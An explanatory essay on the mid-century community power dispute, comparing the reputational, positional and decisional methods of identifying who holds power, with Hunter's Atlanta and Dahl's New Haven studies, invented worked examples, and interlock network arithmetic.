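# Reputational, positional and decisional methods of finding out who holds power

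## What the community power dispute was about

Community power is the distribution of influence over public decisions in a town or city, such as where a road goes, which school gets a new building, and who runs for mayor. In the 1950s and 1960s, American sociologists and political scientists disagreed sharply over who held that influence in the cities they studied and how to find out. The sociologist Floyd Hunter concluded that a small circle of business leaders ran Atlanta, while the political scientist Robert Dahl concluded that no such circle ran New Haven, Connecticut. They had used different methods, and each camp came to suspect that the other's conclusion was a result of its method.

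Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) opens with the question behind the dispute, which is who actually governs when nearly every adult may vote but knowledge, wealth, social position and access to officials are unequal. In New Haven, two parties contested elections, turnout was fairly high, and officials by and large counted the votes honestly. Yet in 1957 the fifty largest property owners, mostly corporations, made up less than one-sixteenth of one per cent of the taxpayers and held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's real estate. In 1949 more than one family in five had lived on less than $1,000 a year, while one in forty had $10,000 or more. A tenant and a bank president each cast one vote, but the president can also pay for campaigns and telephone the mayor. If those advantages outweigh votes, we can learn little from an election result about who runs the city.

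### Two answers

Elite theory is the view that a small, cohesive group, usually of business leaders, decides the important matters. Its proponents reason that influence takes resources, so the few people who hold most of the resources also hold most of the influence. Modern proponents also have to suppose that much of this happens out of sight. Dahl explains that mayors, party chairmen and city officials in most American cities no longer come from the richest families or the biggest firms, so if the wealthy rule, they must rule through other people. In that case, a researcher who looked for the rulers by listing the officials at city hall would miss them.

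The name "elite theory" causes some confusion. Robert Michels, Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto, the European writers who first made elites a subject of theory, are known for holding that rule by a minority is unavoidable. Hunter and his fellow sociologist C. Wright Mills did not think so. Domhoff, in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, stresses that both men wanted more equality and more participation, and that "elitist" was their opponents' word for them. (G. William Domhoff is a party to the dispute: he has spent decades defending the core of Hunter's findings.)

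Pluralism is the view that different groups win on different issues and no single group rules. This is compatible with unequal influence. In Dahl's version, inequalities in a modern city are "dispersed". A factory owner has money but may be unpopular, a ward politician has votes but little money, and neither can simply convert one advantage into all the others. He contrasts this with early New Haven, where the same few families had the wealth, the education, the pulpits and the public offices.

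Elite theorists and pluralists both accept that only a small number of people take a direct part in most decisions. They disagree about whether the same people take part in every issue, whether those people act together, and how much they have to worry about voters. Many positions are possible between the two theories. The encyclopedia article *Community Power Studies* points out that scholars have tended to treat pluralism as proven once they fail to find a controlling elite, although a city can lack a controlling elite and still leave its poorer residents with almost no voice. *Neo-Pluralism* (1983) adds that the theories are hard to compare because much of the leading work on elites concerned the whole nation, while pluralists often studied single towns.

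### Power, and three ways of looking for it

Most later writers start from the definition Dahl gave in his 1957 article *The Concept of Power*. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would do so anyway, but a policeman who diverts traffic does.

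Dahl put this into numbers. Let p₁ be the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power over B, for that action and that response, is

M = p₁ − p₂

Dahl's example is a student who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.98. If the threat changed nothing, M would be zero and there would be no power, even if the student read the book gladly. Dahl added that A has to act before B responds, and that there has to be some connection between them. To show why the order matters, he imagines a company whose president announces policies that everyone obeys at once. An investigator then discovers that the head of the sales department had proposed every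 one of those policies to the president beforehand.

Nobody can observe both probabilities in a real city, because the council votes only once. Dahl recognized this and expected researchers to need working substitutes for the formal definition, which would differ from each other in important ways. Three substitutes dominate the study of community power, though not everyone who used them started from Dahl's definition.

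- **The reputational method.** The researcher asks informed people whom they believe to have influence, and treats those whom they name most often as the powerful. The raw material is opinion, from people who may know the town well.
- **The positional method.** The researcher lists who holds the important formal posts in government, business and civic life, and traces the links between those posts, such as an interlock (a tie between two organisations that share a director). The assumption is that posts carry the money, staff and authority with which people get things done.
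- **The decisional method.** The researcher picks particular decisions and reconstructs, from interviews, documents and observation, who proposed what, who objected and who got their way. Those who repeatedly carry or block proposals count as powerful.

Domhoff says the reputational method finds who stands out, the positional method who sits in positions of authority, and the decisional method who wins. Actual studies mixed the methods. Scott (2012), in *Studying Power*, notes that Hunter and Dahl both began by identifying people in prominent positions and only then used different methods. Scott prefers to start from positions, so he has some stake in this observation, but it is accurate.

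### One road, three lists of names

The methods can give very different answers, as an invented case shows. A town has to choose a route for a new main road. The southern route is cheaper and passes close to the shops, but it requires demolishing a street of rented houses. The northern route crosses farmland. The town engineer recommends the southern route, but eight months later the council votes seven to four for the northern one.

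Suppose a researcher using the reputational method asks thirty people who know the town (the newspaper editor, lawyers, clergy, head teachers) who gets things done there. Twenty-two name Edith Marsh, who owns the department store and wanted the southern route.

A second researcher uses the positional method, which relies on company reports and lists of committee members rather than anyone's opinion. He finds that Paul Renner, president of the savings bank, is also a director of the hospital and the water company and chairs the planning commission. No one else in town holds posts in so many organisations. Renner's commission had sent the council both routes without recommending either.

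A third researcher, using the decisional method, reads the minutes of every meeting about the road, then interviews the people who spoke. Councillor Ruth Bell was the first to propose the northern route. A tenants' association from the threatened street filled the public seats three times, and four councillors say this changed their minds. The researcher's list of the powerful includes Bell and the association, but not Marsh or Renner.

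None of the three made a mistake in collecting facts, but someone who read only one of the files would think either that a merchant leads the town, that the town centres on a bank, or that organised tenants there can beat the engineer. Each file also leaves something uncertain. Marsh may lose on roads and win on everything else, or her reputation may be left over from her father's day. Renner may have stayed silent because he didn't care, or because either route suited him. Bell's win was a single vote on an issue that the researcher chose.

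A haulage firm on the north side complicates the third file. The northern route saves the firm money, but the firm did nothing to bring it about. The firm's wishes and the council's decision are congruent, meaning that they agree whether or not the firm caused the decision. By Dahl's measure, the firm's power over the council here is zero. A careless researcher who only compared wishes with outcomes would still count the firm among the winners.

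### How the dispute unfolded

The earliest of these studies, Robert and Helen Lynd's *Middletown* (1929) and *Middletown in Transition* (1937), portrayed Muncie, Indiana, as a town dominated by its business class. Studies of that generation dealt with power in passing. Hunter made it the subject of *Community Power Structure* (1953), for which he asked people in Atlanta who the leaders were. Three years later, Mills extended the argument to the national level in *The Power Elite*, which located power in the top posts of corporations, the federal executive and the military.

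Dahl replied in 1958 with "A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model", which argued that neither Mills nor Hunter had tested his claim against a series of specific decisions. Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger, who both worked on the New Haven study, criticised Hunter further in articles published in 1959 and 1960. Polsby also proposed that pluralist researchers choose issues, watch what people do about them, and not assume at the outset that anybody rules. Dahl carried out such a study in *Who Governs?*, covering three issue areas (fields of public decisions that a researcher studies together): urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. He found largely different leaders in each.

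Criticism of the pluralists followed within a year. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that a record of decisions misses nondecisions, in which someone suppresses a demand before it comes up for a decision. Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that the powerful can also shape what other people want.

Researchers in the later 1970s and 1980s changed the question somewhat. Harvey Molotch proposed in 1976 that studies of power in American cities should look for the people who profit when land is used more intensively. Here, "growth coalition" means the landowners, businesses and officials who work together towards that end. Domhoff took up the idea in 1983, and John Logan and Molotch developed it at book length in 1987. Clarence Stone's 1989 study of Atlanta popularized the idea of the urban regime, a lasting informal arrangement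 through which public and private bodies govern a city together. Stone was less interested in who wins conflicts than in who has to cooperate before a city can act.

### Why the two disciplines expected different things

Bachrach and Baratz noticed that sociologists consistently found power in a city to be centralised, while political scientists just as consistently found it spread out. This split is unlikely to be a coincidence, and part of the explanation is what each group had been studying beforehand.

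Many of the sociologists came to city politics from research on social class. They had spent years documenting how income, schooling, club membership and marriage were linked within a town, so they had good reason to expect political influence to follow the same pattern. Hunter had also worked for community agencies in several cities before he became an academic. Political scientists had been studying parties, elections and public offices, and they knew how much a determined mayor could do with legal authority, jobs to hand out and a popular following. Dahl complained that the usual explanations of democracy, including elite theory, left little room for politicians to be more than someone else's agents.

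The dispute also involved some professional irritation. Lawrence Herson, a political scientist, surveyed the sociologists' work for his colleagues (*In the Footsteps of Community Power*, 1961). He found the sociologists announcing as discoveries things political scientists had long known, such as that the nominal holders of power are often not the real ones. Domhoff, from the other side, writes that political scientists had a near monopoly on the study of government until Hunter arrived, and that they doubted interviews with professionals and alleged leaders could reveal who ruled.

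These starting points affected where people looked. Hunter's side tended to assume that elected officials can do little without the cooperation of those who control investment, so it made sense to begin outside city hall. If instead elections make officials responsive and give them a base of their own, power should show in open fights over public policy. Researchers only tended to divide by discipline, though. Stone, a political scientist, used the decisional method among others, and according to Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research, and the Failures of Mainstream Political Science*, his work on Atlanta largely vindicated Hunter.

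Participants and later commentators disagree about what the dispute concerned. Domhoff reads Dahl's 1957 article on the concept of power as the first attack on Hunter, because it criticises an unnamed study of a community's power structure that is recognisably Hunter's. Baldwin argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that the abstract concept of power had little or nothing to do with the dispute. In his view, the two sides were arguing about methods and working definitions, and if any large idea was at stake, it was democracy. Baldwin's reading fits the road scheme better, because the three researchers could all accept Dahl's definition and still name different people as powerful.

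Dahl limited his definition to relations among people because these would keep researchers busy enough. The question of who holds power can also be asked about people and AI systems that share decisions. At a bank, for example, a program might recommend whether to grant each loan, and a loan officer might sign the papers. An investigator could ask the staff whose judgement counts, look up who has the authority to sign, or check the files on which the officer and the program disagreed to see whose position the final outcome matched. The bank's rules may give the officer every decision, while the files show that the program's recommendation stood in nearly every disagreement.

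## The reputational method: asking who has influence

Floyd Hunter ran a neighbourhood club for poor boys in Atlanta until 1948, when his employers fired him for letting the presidential candidate Henry Wallace use a room in their building for a speech against segregation. He then studied sociology at the University of North Carolina and returned to Atlanta for his dissertation, as Domhoff recounts in *Atlanta*. The resulting book, *Community Power Structure*, opens with the complaint that policies on vital matters "seem to appear suddenly" and that most citizens don't know where they started or who is behind them.

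This partly explains Hunter's choice of method. If a policy starts in a private conversation, nobody can look up who started it, so he asked people close enough to such conversations to know about them.

### From 175 names to forty

Hunter's procedure went roughly like this.

1. He collected four lists of leaders. The Chamber of Commerce gave him names from business, the League of Women Voters names from government, and the Community Council names from civic affairs. Newspaper people and civic leaders supplied a fourth list, for "society" and wealth.
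2. He gave the lists to 14 people who knew the city well (his "judges") and asked them to pick the ten most influential people on each.
3. He counted the judges' votes and kept the forty people with the most.
4. He interviewed as many of the forty as he could, which turned out to be 27. He asked them who the most important leaders were, how well they knew the others on the list, and what the two biggest issues before the community were.
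5. He drew sociograms, which are charts with a point for each person and a line for each relationship, and looked for clusters.

Domhoff puts the starting lists at 175 names. Edwards (1963) gives "more than 175" in *Power Structure and Its Communication Behavior in San Jose, Costa Rica*, a thesis that applied the method to another city. Edwards also sorts the forty by occupation, but his groups add up to 39 because he counts six bankers and investors where Hunter has seven. With that corrected, eleven of the forty ran large commercial businesses, seven ran banks or investment firms, and five had major industrial responsibilities. Six were professionals (five lawyers and a dentist), two led unions, and five had no office or business to run. Only four were government officials, even though one of the four starting lists was for government.

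The choice of the forty leaders depended on who the judges were. Hunter wanted a panel that represented different religions, sexes, ages and ethnic groups, as well as business and the professions. According to Scott, he made no attempt to represent other occupations, so the panel did not reflect the views of bus drivers, for example, on who ran Atlanta.

The people Hunter interviewed mostly agreed with the judges. Only five people from outside the list received four or more nominations, and Hunter added all five. Domhoff takes this as proof that the printed list did not constrain anyone's answers. It is some evidence, but people given forty names will probably choose mostly from them, and the interviewees were themselves on the list. Hunter called the forty a representative sample of the city's leaders, not a complete list, but as Scott objects, he had no sampling rule that would make them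 representative.

### Policy-makers and the people who carried out policy

Most of the people Hunter interviewed believed that a small number of men held power in Atlanta, mainly the owners, top executives and lawyers of the biggest banks, department stores and other companies. These men lived in the same neighbourhood, belonged to the same clubs and sat on one another's boards. They also had firm opinions about who among them was gaining or losing influence.

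Hunter was mainly interested in how a policy got started. Typically, a few businessmen talked an idea over at lunch or at a club. If they liked it, they sounded out friends in other circles, and then perhaps took it to the "49 Club" or the "101 Club", both private discussion groups. A committee might form, and someone might plant a background story in the newspaper. The sponsors could still drop the idea at this stage, and often did if they expected resistance from voluntary associations or the public. The Chamber of Commerce or a civic organisation proposed it openly only when the sponsors were sure of it.

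Other people then put these decisions into effect. Hunter put the professions, the government and business bureaucracies, the churches and the political organisations in this second group. Officials had authority, but on large matters they used it to carry out what businessmen had already decided. Edwards recalls a passage in which the governor comes to a "Mr. Treat" (Hunter used pseudonyms throughout) for advice, when one might expect Mr. Treat to go to the governor.

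Hunter doubted that power in a city of Atlanta's size formed a single pyramid, and wrote of several "pyramids". The businessmen belonged to overlapping "crowds", each with a central figure, and some independent men moved between them. Leaders specialised to some extent, so bankers might lead on one issue and utility executives on another, but these specialists all came from the same downtown business community. The publisher's summary of the 1969 paperback of Hunter's *Community Power Structure* overstates his claim by describing a small, stable group that is "responsible for whatever is done, or not done".

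Hunter also found that leaders agreed closely on what the issues were. Of the 26 who answered that question, 23 named the plan for growth drawn up by the Central Atlanta Improvement Association, a downtown business group. Nine named a plan for new highways, and every other issue got fewer than five mentions. When he put the same question to 14 planners and welfare workers, housing and slum improvement tied with the growth plan at four votes each.

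### Why Hunter made a separate study of Black leaders

No Black person appeared on the main list. Scott gives two explanations, both of which Hunter accepted. Black people in the segregated South of the time had little power over the city as a whole, and the informants were unwilling or unable to recognise those who did have some. We cannot determine from the list alone how much each explanation contributed, because either would have kept Black people off it.

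To remedy this, Hunter interviewed 34 Black leaders separately, asking most of the questions he had put to the forty. He concluded that Black Atlanta had its own power structure, with complicated ties to the white one. Its leaders also had different priorities, naming better schools and housing as the main issues.

Scott calls this an ad hoc extension of the research, which seems fair, since Hunter added it to fill a gap his own procedure had created. Anyone who uses the method has the same problem, and the gap may be less obvious elsewhere. A reputational list shows whom a particular set of people regard as powerful, so the researcher has to know which groups in the city the informants belong to and which they don't.

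### Later variants

The method was cheap and easy to copy, and researchers soon began to alter it. Rice (1982), in *Who Rules in Local Communities*, sorts the variants by their number of steps. In a one-step study, the informants name the leaders. In a two-step study, such as Hunter's, a panel chooses them from a list that somebody else compiled.

William D'Antonio, William Form and other sociologists dropped the prepared list. They let "knowledgeables", the counterparts of Hunter's judges, name whomever they liked in interviews, so that a compiler's omissions could not affect the result. Orrin Klapp and Vincent Padgett followed this approach in the Mexican border city of Tijuana, asking 30 people to name the ten most influential people in the community. They treated everyone named by at least three of them as a top influential. Charles Bonjean added a step at the end, asking the people on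 the final list to rank one another.

In snowball nomination, each informant also names the next people to ask. The political scientist Alfred de Grazia gives instructions for it in his manual *Discovering National Elites*. The researcher can start with a hotel manager, who might refer him to the secretary of the chamber of commerce, who refers him to others, until the referrals lead back to people he has already met. De Grazia advises the researcher to listen without revealing what he has heard so far, because revealing it would influence the replies. He also thinks that strangers do better at this than locals, because people expect a newcomer to ask silly questions.

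The chain closes when the informants have named everyone they know of and think worth mentioning. They may still have missed influential people, so De Grazia is too optimistic in saying that the researcher has by then "covered the field". In Hunter's Atlanta, a chain that began at the Chamber of Commerce could have closed without reaching a Black leader. Starting several chains in different parts of town would help.

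Other researchers asked about particular issues. De Grazia has the researcher ask each informant to name two major issues, and then to say which of the people already named make policy on them. Edwards identified 29 influentials in San José and obtained ratings of their general influence and their influence on two specific matters, an orphanage project and a new-industry project. A researcher who does this can at least check whether the people with the best general reputations are also the ones whom informants connect with particular projects.

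### How many votes make a leader?

All of these variants produce a count of nominations, and the researcher then has to decide how many are enough. Suppose 20 informants each choose 10 people from a list of 175. That makes 200 nominations. If the informants knew nothing and chose at random, the average person on the list would still receive

20 × 10 / 175 ≈ 1.14 votes.

Some people would get more than that by luck. Each informant has a 10 in 175 chance of picking any given person, so the probability that this person receives exactly k votes is

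P(k) = C(20, k) × (10/175)^k × (165/175)^(20−k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k informants out of 20. Adding up these probabilities gives the number of people who would pass any given cut-off by chance.

For comparison, imagine a survey of informants who do know something. Four people get twelve or more votes each, six people get between six and nine, ten people get four, and eight people get three. Another 21 people get one or two votes each, and 126 get none.

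| Votes required | People expected to qualify if all informants guess | People who qualify in the imagined survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 18.0 | 28 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 4 |

From the same answers, one researcher could report that four people run the town and another that 28 do. The cut-off of three is too low here, since informants who were only guessing would still produce 18 leaders. With a cut-off of five or more, chance no longer plausibly explains most of the names. Above that level, there is no arithmetical reason to prefer a group of ten to a group of four.

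Passing this test only shows that the informants agree with one another more than they would by guessing. They may agree because they have all observed the same influential people, or because they all read the same newspaper.

Hunter's baseline was higher. If each of his 14 judges picked ten names from each of the four lists, they cast 560 votes, or 3.2 per name on average, so three votes would have been slightly below average. He kept the top forty names instead of setting a minimum number of votes, so the size of the group was his choice and is not evidence about Atlanta. The five names that the interviewees added are stronger evidence than they seem, because the interviewees could have named anyone in the city and several of them still named the same person.

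Bonjean claimed that his ranking step removed the arbitrary cut-off. A ranking puts people in order, but a researcher can tell where the leaders end only if the scores drop sharply at some point, and they may not. De Grazia suggests asking the judges for 25 names out of 100, or for 10 if the researcher has less time for interviews.

### Objections and replies

Political scientists attacked almost every part of this procedure. Raymond Wolfinger's articles of 1960 and 1962 were probably the most hostile, and he titled the second "A Plea for a Decent Burial".

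#### Reputation is not power

Nelson Polsby dismissed the informants' answers as opinions from second-hand sources, and Wolfinger argued that people are poor observers of who has influence. Lawrence Herson, in *In the Footsteps of Community Power*, thought Wolfinger's point was a strong one, and added that psychologists had found that people's perceptions are distorted by their own values and those of their groups. For example, a banker who thinks bankers should run the city may easily come to believe that they do.

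William D'Antonio and Eugene Erickson replied that the critics had not proved their case empirically, and that the technique was highly reliable and did seem to measure general influence in a community. The evidence for its reliability is good. M. Kent Jennings, a political scientist with no wish to vindicate Hunter, repeated the exercise in Atlanta some years later, and Domhoff reports that his list included 23 of Hunter's top 27. This doesn't settle whether the reputations are accurate, because informants who share a mistake will repeat it reliably. To test accuracy, a researcher has to compare the reputations with something other than opinion. Jennings did so, and concluded that most of the people with a reputation for influence had influenced at least one issue.

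William Gamson, who studied reputation in New England communities, argued that a reputation for influence is itself a resource, because people listen to someone they believe to be influential. Asking about reputation shows who has this resource, whether or not they are using it. Rice quotes Gamson as saying that the method's value lies in "how well it measures reputation, not its connection with influence behavior". This is a sound defence of the method, but it supports a smaller claim than Hunter's, since Hunter said that his businessmen made policy.

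Herson, though generally unimpressed by the sociologists, pointed out in Hunter's defence that *Community Power Structure* also contains accounts of how particular political issues turned out, and a long series of anecdotes that support its main conclusion. Historians and lawyers routinely rely on such accumulated evidence. It has to be interpreted carefully, and Herson thought that neither Hunter nor his followers had made full use of it, but it means that the case for a business elite in Atlanta never rested only on the votes.

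#### Informants may not mean the same thing by "power"

Polsby asked how anyone could know that the judges all applied the same standard for a "top" leader, and that Hunter shared it. One judge might have thought of wealth, another of getting things built, and another of who was most respected.

Hunter's interviews show that the wording of the question can change who is ranked first. Most of the people he interviewed said the chairman of Coca-Cola was the most important leader in Atlanta. But when asked who would be the best man to head a new policy committee, 21 of the 27 chose the chairman of the power company. The explanation was that the Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national affairs, including Dwight Eisenhower's presidential campaign, and left most local matters to his vice presidents and lawyers.

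This is a real problem, but researchers can reduce it by asking several narrower questions and following up when the answers differ. D'Antonio and Erickson were also unworried by the overlap with social status, because they thought it unsurprising that people with high status also have influence. That may be true, but the overlap makes it harder to know whether an informant is reporting status or influence.

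#### The question presupposes an elite

The political scientists Herbert Kaufman and Victor Jones reviewed Hunter's book in 1954. They complained that asking who the power elite are and how they operate assumes that a power elite exists. They said Hunter had portrayed only "one of the groups having some power over some things at some times" (quoted in Eitzen's *A Study of the Voluntary Association Memberships of Formal Community Leaders*). Wolfinger made the related objection that a ranking of leaders does not show whether they are allies or enemies.

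Critics of the method were right that any vote count has a top forty, even in a city where nobody has much influence. But the researcher goes on to study the relations between the people on the list, which may or may not reveal a ruling group. In San José, Edwards used the reputational method and found no one who "ran the city". The influentials formed two cliques, one tied to the governing party and the other to the opposition, with intermediaries who talked to both. Delbert Miller applied Hunter's methods in Seattle and in Bristol, England, and did not find a solid ruling group in either city.

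Kaufman and Jones also said that Hunter had not shown that Atlanta would have run differently without its forty leaders. In Dahl's terms, Hunter had no estimate of p₂. Hunter's account of how policies began helps somewhat, since an idea that started at a businessmen's lunch might not have come up otherwise. But perhaps any growing city of that size would have built the highways. The reputational method offers no way to find out, and nobody seems to have fully answered this objection.

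Hunter's critics also said that he had ignored the constraints that people lower down placed on the leaders. This criticism is too strong, because Hunter reported that businessmen dropped proposals when they expected resistance, though he did not try to measure how often this happened.

#### Influence on one issue is read as influence on all

Polsby pointed out that informants' answers may reflect the issues they happen to find important at the time, and that other issues may have affected the community just as much. For example, somebody who has just won a fight over a hospital will come to mind when an interviewer asks for influential people. Wolfinger held that the method assumes a leader is equally powerful on every issue, which he considered obviously false.

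The assumption is false, but Hunter probably did not hold it, since he wrote that different crowds led on different issues. However, his general question gave him no way to measure the differences. A leader who decides everything and a leader who decides only about banking and transport might get the same number of votes. The issue-specific questions that de Grazia and Edwards used address this problem directly and add only a few minutes to each interview. But they bring back the choice of which issues to ask about, which the general question avoided.

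### What informants know that public records leave out

The Coca-Cola chairman shows what a researcher can gain by asking. The people Hunter interviewed knew that the chairman's vice presidents and lawyers acted for him on local committees, while someone reading the committees' minutes might have taken them for independent civic leaders. De Grazia remarks that many influential people are not joiners and prefer to work through others, so he tells researchers to ask specifically for people who do little committee work but influence those who do.

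Informants can also describe proposals that never became public. If three businessmen drop a plan because they expect the neighbourhood associations to fight it, there is no vote to count and often no document to find, but any of the three could tell an interviewer about it. Informants can also report changes in a person's standing. A company's list of directors stays the same while its chairman is losing influence, but his friends may notice within months.

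The method depends on informants who are well placed and willing to talk. De Grazia warns that even the most influential people often know only part of what goes on. He was more confident that they would talk, because in his experience powerful men enjoy discussing power with anyone who is not out to expose them. Even so, Hunter did not interview 13 of his 40 leaders.

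## The positional method: offices, clubs and shared directors

Company reports, official registers and club directories name the people in important posts even if those people decline to be interviewed, so a researcher who relies on them won't lose a third of his leaders, as Hunter did. The positional method also works for periods that few people can remember. Wolfgang Zapf traced Germany's elites from 1919 to 1961, through three changes of regime. Hoffmann-Lange (2018), in *Methods of Elite Identification*, counts such historical studies among the method's strengths. The method is also reliable, because anyone who follows the researcher's selection rules should arrive at the same names.

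### From institutions to a list of names

Hoffmann-Lange divides the procedure into steps, roughly as follows.

1. Decide how many people to study. This usually depends on money and staff, and studies have ranged from a few hundred people to 5,000 or more.
2. Choose the sectors of society to include, such as politics, business, the armed forces or the press.
3. Choose the most important organisations in each sector.
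4. Decide which posts in those organisations count as top posts.
5. Find out who holds them.

To find out whether these people form a single group, researchers then look for overlaps, such as two companies that share a director or a person who appears in two sectors.

C. Wright Mills applied a version of this procedure to the whole United States in *The Power Elite*. He chose the economic, political and military hierarchies. For the economic hierarchy, as Scott describes it, he listed everyone with assets of $30 million or more and the holders of the "top two or three command posts" in each of the hundred or so largest corporations. His "political directorate" included the President, Vice President, Speaker, Cabinet and Supreme Court, plus posts that had grown in importance during the century, such as the under-secretaries and the White House staff. The "warlords" were the generals and admirals,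 especially those in the Pentagon. Mills took the names from documents and in most cases covered three generations. He was more interested in the posts than in the individuals because he thought nobody has much power without a post.

Mills had no rule for choosing a hundred corporations, or two or three posts in each. Scott thinks any such boundary is bound to be somewhat arbitrary, and asks only that researchers state it clearly and apply it consistently. That is reasonable, but the choice of boundary can change the result a great deal.

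The share of corporate leaders who have held high government office depends on who counts as a corporate leader. In an invented country, 15 of the chief executives of the 50 largest firms have held such office (30 per cent), as have 60 of the chief executives of the 500 largest (12 per cent). If every firm has a board of twelve and nobody sits on two boards, counting all directors gives 90 of 600 for the 50 largest firms (15 per cent) and 420 of 6,000 for the 500 largest (7 per cent). A researcher could therefore use the same records to report that nearly a third of corporate leaders have served in government or that one in fourteen has. The broadest definition gives the smallest percentage but the largest number of people, so readers need both the percentage and the number.

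The number of posts in each sector also matters. Researchers who surveyed the German elite in 1995 listed 3,941 people in 14 sectors. If such a list contains a thousand civil servants and a hundred generals, the "average" member of the elite will look like a civil servant, even if the generals have more influence. Hoffmann-Lange points out that a researcher could correct for this only by weighting each person by influence, which requires a study of decisions.

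### Counting shared directors

Researchers have paid most attention to one kind of overlap, the interlock, in which a director sits on more than one firm's board. They record the data in a table with a row for each director and a column for each firm. An entry is 1 if the director sits on that firm's board and 0 if not. Table B below shows four invented directors and three firms.

| B | Bank | Water company | Store |
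| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ames | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Burke | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dunn | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To find out how many directors two firms share, take their two columns, multiply the entries in each row, and add up the products. A row contributes 1 only if that director sits on both boards. For the bank and the water company this gives

1×1 + 1×1 + 1×0 + 0×0 = 2

Doing the same for every pair of columns gives the matrix product BᵀB, where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped.

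| BᵀB | Bank | Water company | Store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Water company | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Store | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each number on the diagonal is the size of a board, and each of the others is the number of directors that two boards share. Multiplying in the other order, BBᵀ, gives the number of boards that any two directors share. Ames and Burke, for example, share 2. The sociologist Ronald Breiger explained this way of reading memberships in 1974, and Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Floyd Hunter, and a Half-Century of Power Structure Research*, treats it as one of the foundations of the field.

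Density is the share of possible ties that exist. With n firms there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if L of those pairs share at least one director,

density = L / [n(n − 1)/2]

Three firms make three pairs, and two of these pairs share a director, so the density is 2/3. Centrality is the prominence of a single member. Its simplest form, degree, is the number of other firms with which a firm shares a director, which is 2 for the bank and 1 for each of the others. Some researchers also count the shared directors, and would say the bank has three connections to two organisations.

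Directors with many seats affect these measures far more than other directors, because a director with k seats creates k(k − 1)/2 ties. Two seats create one tie and three seats create three ties. Chu and Davis (2016) note in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* that the lawyer Vernon Jordan, who sat on nine boards for much of the 1980s and 1990s, created 36.

The positional method depends on recognising when two entries refer to the same person. Chu and Davis found thousands of inconsistencies in the dataset that researchers on interlocks use most often. Some directors appeared under several identifiers. In other cases, different people with similar names appeared as one person, which creates interlocks that never existed.

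### The overlap between New Haven's notables

Dahl made a positional count of his own in New Haven, to see whether the city's business leaders were also its high society. His social notables were the 231 families who had attended the debutante ball at the New Haven Lawn Club in 1951, 1958 or 1959. His 238 economic notables qualified under any of four rules:

- president or chairman of a corporation whose property was among the fifty highest assessments in the city in any year from 1953 to 1957
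- owner, alone or in a group, of property assessed at $250,000 or more
- director of at least three firms above certain sizes
- director of any New Haven bank

Only 24 people were on both lists, about a tenth of each. Dahl concluded that the two groups were largely separate.

In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff redrew both lists. August Hollingshead and Frederick Redlich had found in an earlier study of the city that club membership was the most accurate guide to a family's social standing. Domhoff therefore defined the upper class as the members of the Lawn Club, the New Haven Country Club and the Graduate Club, roughly 1,350 families. For the economic list, he took the city's firms with at least $1 million in assets in 1959, added the larger law firms, and traced the directors and partners they had in common. The resulting network had 416 people, 319 of whom lived locally.

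| Group | People | In at least one of the three clubs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board of the First New Haven National Bank | 25 | 96% |
| Local people on two or more boards | 91 | 80% |
| People in both the 1959 network and Dahl's economic list | 139 | 70% |
| All local directors and law partners in the network | 319 | 56% |
| Dahl's economic notables | 238 | 43% |

The last row uses Dahl's own economic list, so replacing the ball with the clubs alone raised the overlap from 10 to 43 per cent. The economic definition explains most of the remaining lack of overlap. By these percentages, about 102 of Dahl's 238 economic notables belonged to a club, and about 97 of those were among the 139 who were also in Domhoff's network. That leaves only about five club members among the other 99. Dahl's rules had combined directors of the larger firms, most of whom belonged to the clubs, with other people,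 almost none of whom did.

Domhoff identifies many of the others. Thirty were small businesspeople and property owners, such as car dealers and motel owners, and 22 were directors of two small banks. Eight were executives of companies with headquarters elsewhere, and 14 had died or given up their directorships by 1959. He also criticises the ball list. Some of the 1951 guests might have been dead or retired by 1958, and others may have been relatives from out of town. Nearly a third of the 1958 and 1959 guests were Yale professors or administrators, who were unlikely to appear on a list of business leaders.

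These criticisms are fair, but the club list is almost six times as long as the ball list, and a longer list will include more businessmen. Dahl found about ten economic notables for every hundred families at the ball. The clubs had about eight, so economic notables were, if anything, slightly more common at the ball.

A more useful comparison is with a random sample of residents. According to Domhoff, the club families made up 0.8 per cent of the county's population, so 238 residents chosen at random would have included about two members of those families, whereas Dahl's list had about 102. Such a sample would be expected to include less than one member of the ball families, and the list had 24. On either definition of high society, New Haven's economic notables were dozens of times more likely than other residents to belong to it, though most of them did not. Domhoff has shown that the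 people who ran the biggest firms mixed socially, but Dahl was right that economic resources in the city as a whole did not belong to one social set.

#### How many firms were in the network?

Domhoff's main article puts 54 of "the 60 million-dollar firms" in the network, while his supplement, *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven: More Details*, puts in 54 of 69. Both counts exclude five law firms, which he adds separately. The 60 are New Haven businesses with $1 million or more in assets, and the 69 are the New Haven banks and corporations in Dun and Bradstreet's *Million Dollar Directory* for 1959. These should be nearly the same firms, and neither description explains the difference. Domhoff may have removed some entries from the directory, or one of the numbers may be a misprint. The network included either 90 or 78 per cent of the large firms, and the lower figure is safer because a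 reader could check it against the directory.

A firm needs to share only one director with any other member to join such a network, so a high percentage does not mean that most of the firms shared directors with each other. Domhoff reports that 96 people had two or more seats: 56 had two, 25 had three, and 15 had between four and seven. By the k(k − 1)/2 rule, they created 286 ties. The 54 firms and five law firms make 1,711 pairs, so if a law partnership counts as a seat, the density was at most about 17 per cent. It would have reached that level only if every tie linked a different pair, but many ties were repeated. The First New Haven National Bank and the Connecticut Savings Bank alone had ten directors in common.

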